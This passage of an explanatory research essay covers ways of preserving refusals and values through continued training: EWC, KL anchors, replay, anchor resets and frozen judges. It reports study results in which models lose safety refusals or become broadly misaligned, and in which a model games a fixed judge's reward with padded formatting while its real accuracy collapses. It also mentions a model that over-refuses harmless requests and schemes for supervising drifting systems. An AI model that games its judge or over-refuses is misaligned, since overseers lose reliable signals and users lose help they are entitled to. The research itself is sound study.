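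*Discrete, compositional, and symbolic representations through attractor dynamics* (Nam, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2023) uses attractors to connect continuous activity with symbols. According to a summary from the Quebec AI institute Mila, the attractors divide the continuous space into basins, each corresponding to a sequence of symbols. A goal stored this way would tolerate noise in the activations. As in the five-unit network, it would survive further learning only if the learning did not move the basins.

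### Anchors that act as springs

An anchor is a penalty in the loss for moving away from a reference copy. The best-known version for weights is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), from *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). To the loss on the new task, it adds

½λ × the sum over all weights of Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* its value in the reference copy, and Fᵢ an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. The number λ sets the overall strength. *EWGN* (2025) likens the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title as the original, found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting on images of digits and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks.

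A KL penalty increases as the word probabilities a model outputs move away from the reference model's. The weights can change freely as long as the outputs stay close.

In the simplest case, the spring has one dimension. Let x be the distance from the reference, and suppose new training pushes x upwards with a force of 1. An anchor with a stiffness of 10 adds 5x² to the loss, so it pulls back with a force of 10x. The two forces balance at x = 0.1, and x stays there until the push stops, as in the earlier arithmetic. Unlike the force pulling back the ball in the double well, the spring's pull never weakens as x grows.

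An anchor can therefore limit how far noise and a steady push move x, but it can't prevent all movement. If refusals fail at an offset of 0.05, an offset of 0.1 is too much. The spring resists useful changes just as strongly, so a new skill that required x to reach 5 would need a push of 50.

### What anchors do to refusals and broader values

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested how well several anchors preserve refusals in *Unforgotten Safety*. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 10,000 examples, then trained it on school maths or on coding. EWC kept the weights near the safety-trained model's. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) kept the final activations on the new training data near that model's. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stored a few hundred harmful requests with the safety-trained model's output scores, and penalised any departure from those scores.

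| Method | Harmful answers after maths | Maths score | Harmful answers after coding | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

EWC protected refusals poorly in one case and blocked more than half of the new learning in the other. This may be partly because EWC sets the strength of its protection using a measure like the one Guo and colleagues used. That measure shrinks as refusals become more certain, so EWC could give the most firmly trained refusals the weakest protection.

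Alssum and colleagues then made some of the maths examples harmful, so that training worked directly against refusal. When a tenth of the data was harmful, LwF and DER both kept the rate of harmful answers below 3 percent. At a fifth, the rate rose to 55.6 percent with LwF but only 3.5 percent with DER, and at three tenths it was 4.8 percent with DER. DER probably does better because its stored requests are the ones for which refusing matters, so the model practises refusing the same kind of request that the harmful examples train it to answer.

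DER's drawback was excessive caution. In the test where a tenth of the data was harmful, its model refused 14 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 3 percent for LwF and 1 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

For values broader than refusal, the best evidence concerns emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on subtly harmful legal advice, after which 25.3 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Adding a KL penalty during training reduced this to 2.2 percent, even though the penalty applied only to the advice being learned. The reduction was similar for medical and security advice.

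The same study also tested whether the KL penalty hinders new learning. One task gave the arithmetic signs new meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning solved 30 to 38 percent of these problems. With the penalty, the model solved at most 1 percent, no more than before training. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, which the model also couldn't answer at first, possibly because the new arithmetic contradicted the reference model's existing predictions, whereas Faroese mostly added new ones.

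Mixing ordinary good examples into the training data worked better overall. Kaczér and colleagues chose examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did. Adding 5 percent of such data to the training set reduced broad misalignment by about 94 percent on average, and the model still learned the new arithmetic.

The KL anchor also protects a model only while it is in place. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment appeared after very little training without the penalty. This is a concern for schedules that weaken the anchor over time. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a fading KL penalty to stop a model from picking up unwanted traits during fine-tuning, and examines how the timing affects both the traits and task performance. Such a schedule may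 suit a single round of training, but a system that kept learning afterwards would no longer have a penalty limiting its drift.

### When the anchor moves

Developers who want a model to keep improving have a reason to move the anchor. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long reinforcement learning, the KL penalty for diverging from the reference model can come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates. Its solution is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that such training stalls after a few hundred steps if the reference stays fixed.

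Repeatedly resetting the anchor can bring large gains over keeping it fixed. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a billion weights to summarise online posts. Its summaries beat the reference summaries 62 percent of the time with a fixed anchor and 78 percent of the time when they kept resetting the anchor.

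But resetting the reference removes the limit on drift. In the spring example, if developers train until the offset settles at 0.1, make that point the new reference, and repeat with the same push, the total offset from the original reference grows by 0.1 each round.

| Rounds of training | Distance from the original, fixed anchor | Distance from the original, anchor reset each round | Distance from the latest anchor |
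|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |

After 100 rounds, the model has moved 100 times as far as it would have with a fixed anchor. Developers who compared each version only with the previous one would measure the same small change every time. If the push had a random direction in each round, the typical distance would be about 1, so resetting the anchor does the most harm when the push keeps the same direction.

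The same holds for KL penalties. Ackermann and colleagues show mathematically that several rounds of training, with the anchor reset each round, have the same ideal result as one round with the original anchor and the penalty divided by the number of rounds. In the spring example, 100 rounds at a stiffness of 10 are equivalent to one round at a stiffness of 0.1, where a push of 1 stretches the spring by 10. According to *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), a fixed reference keeps the search near the initial model, whereas a reference updated every round limits the change in each round but not the total change.

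A weak fixed anchor is also a risky compromise. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case where the average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero. An anchor weak enough to allow the eventual improvement has little effect until most of that loss has occurred. They recommend a strong anchor with frequent resets because they aim to maximize reward. For a value that the reward ignores or opposes, this is the arrangement in the table's third column.

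Developers could instead keep the original reference for prompts that test values and update it only for other prompts. DER comes close to this, since its stored scores never change. But Alssum and colleagues followed the safety training with only one new task. *SafeAnchor* (2026) identifies this as a general gap, because existing methods for preserving safety address a single round of fine-tuning rather than erosion over many rounds.

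### Written goals, frozen judges and resets

Restoring the model to a fixed anchor removes drift, which would accumulate if the anchor were instead updated to match the model. If a system drifts by 0.1 during each task and then restarts from a tested copy, it is never more than 0.1 away from the original, even after 100 tasks. But each restart also erases everything the system has learned since the last one. Forethought accepts that a system can't act competently if it is always being reset, and suggests using experienced systems only for work that needs them. Copies that have learned less would supervise these systems. The supervisors might not understand every action, but they could still block catastrophic ones.

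A goal kept as text is even easier to preserve, because ordinary error correction can keep the file unchanged. But later learning can change how the model interprets the same words, as with the rule "do what my supervisor wants".

Freezing the interpreter as well would avoid this. Forethought proposes using stored minds as judges. They would not have drifted, but they would have to learn how the world had changed before ruling on a new case, and the way they were briefed could sway their verdicts. Forethought therefore suggests that an institution give several copies the same evidence in different orders. If the verdicts depended on the order, the institution would know that something was wrong. It could also give an uninformed copy a short, accurate summary of what an informed copy had concluded, and check whether the uninformed copy would confidently reject it.

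These checks need independent sources. If one drifted system supplied all the briefings and left out the same facts each time, every copy might agree on the wrong answer. The scheme is a proposal for future AI systems, so there are no results on how well it would preserve a value or how much it would reduce learning.

A simpler use of a frozen judge is to reward a model that keeps learning. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on school maths, using a fixed language model's scores from 1 to 5 as the reward. The judge could see the correct answer to every problem, but the trained model's true accuracy still fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. In a similar run with a smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply as the model filled its answers with extra brackets and formatting tags.

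A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and the larger model reached 55.5 percent. A penalty on large gradients, which uses no reference copy, raised this to 67.8 percent. It steers training towards solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward, and Ackermann and colleagues argue that the judge is more reliable for such solutions.

These experiments tested maths, but a model rewarded by a frozen judge of honesty could similarly learn to produce answers that the judge wrongly rates as honest. The judge's approval would then become a less reliable sign of honesty, even though the judge itself hadn't changed. Using the judge only to veto actions, and keeping its verdicts out of the training data, would remove the direct incentive to fool it.
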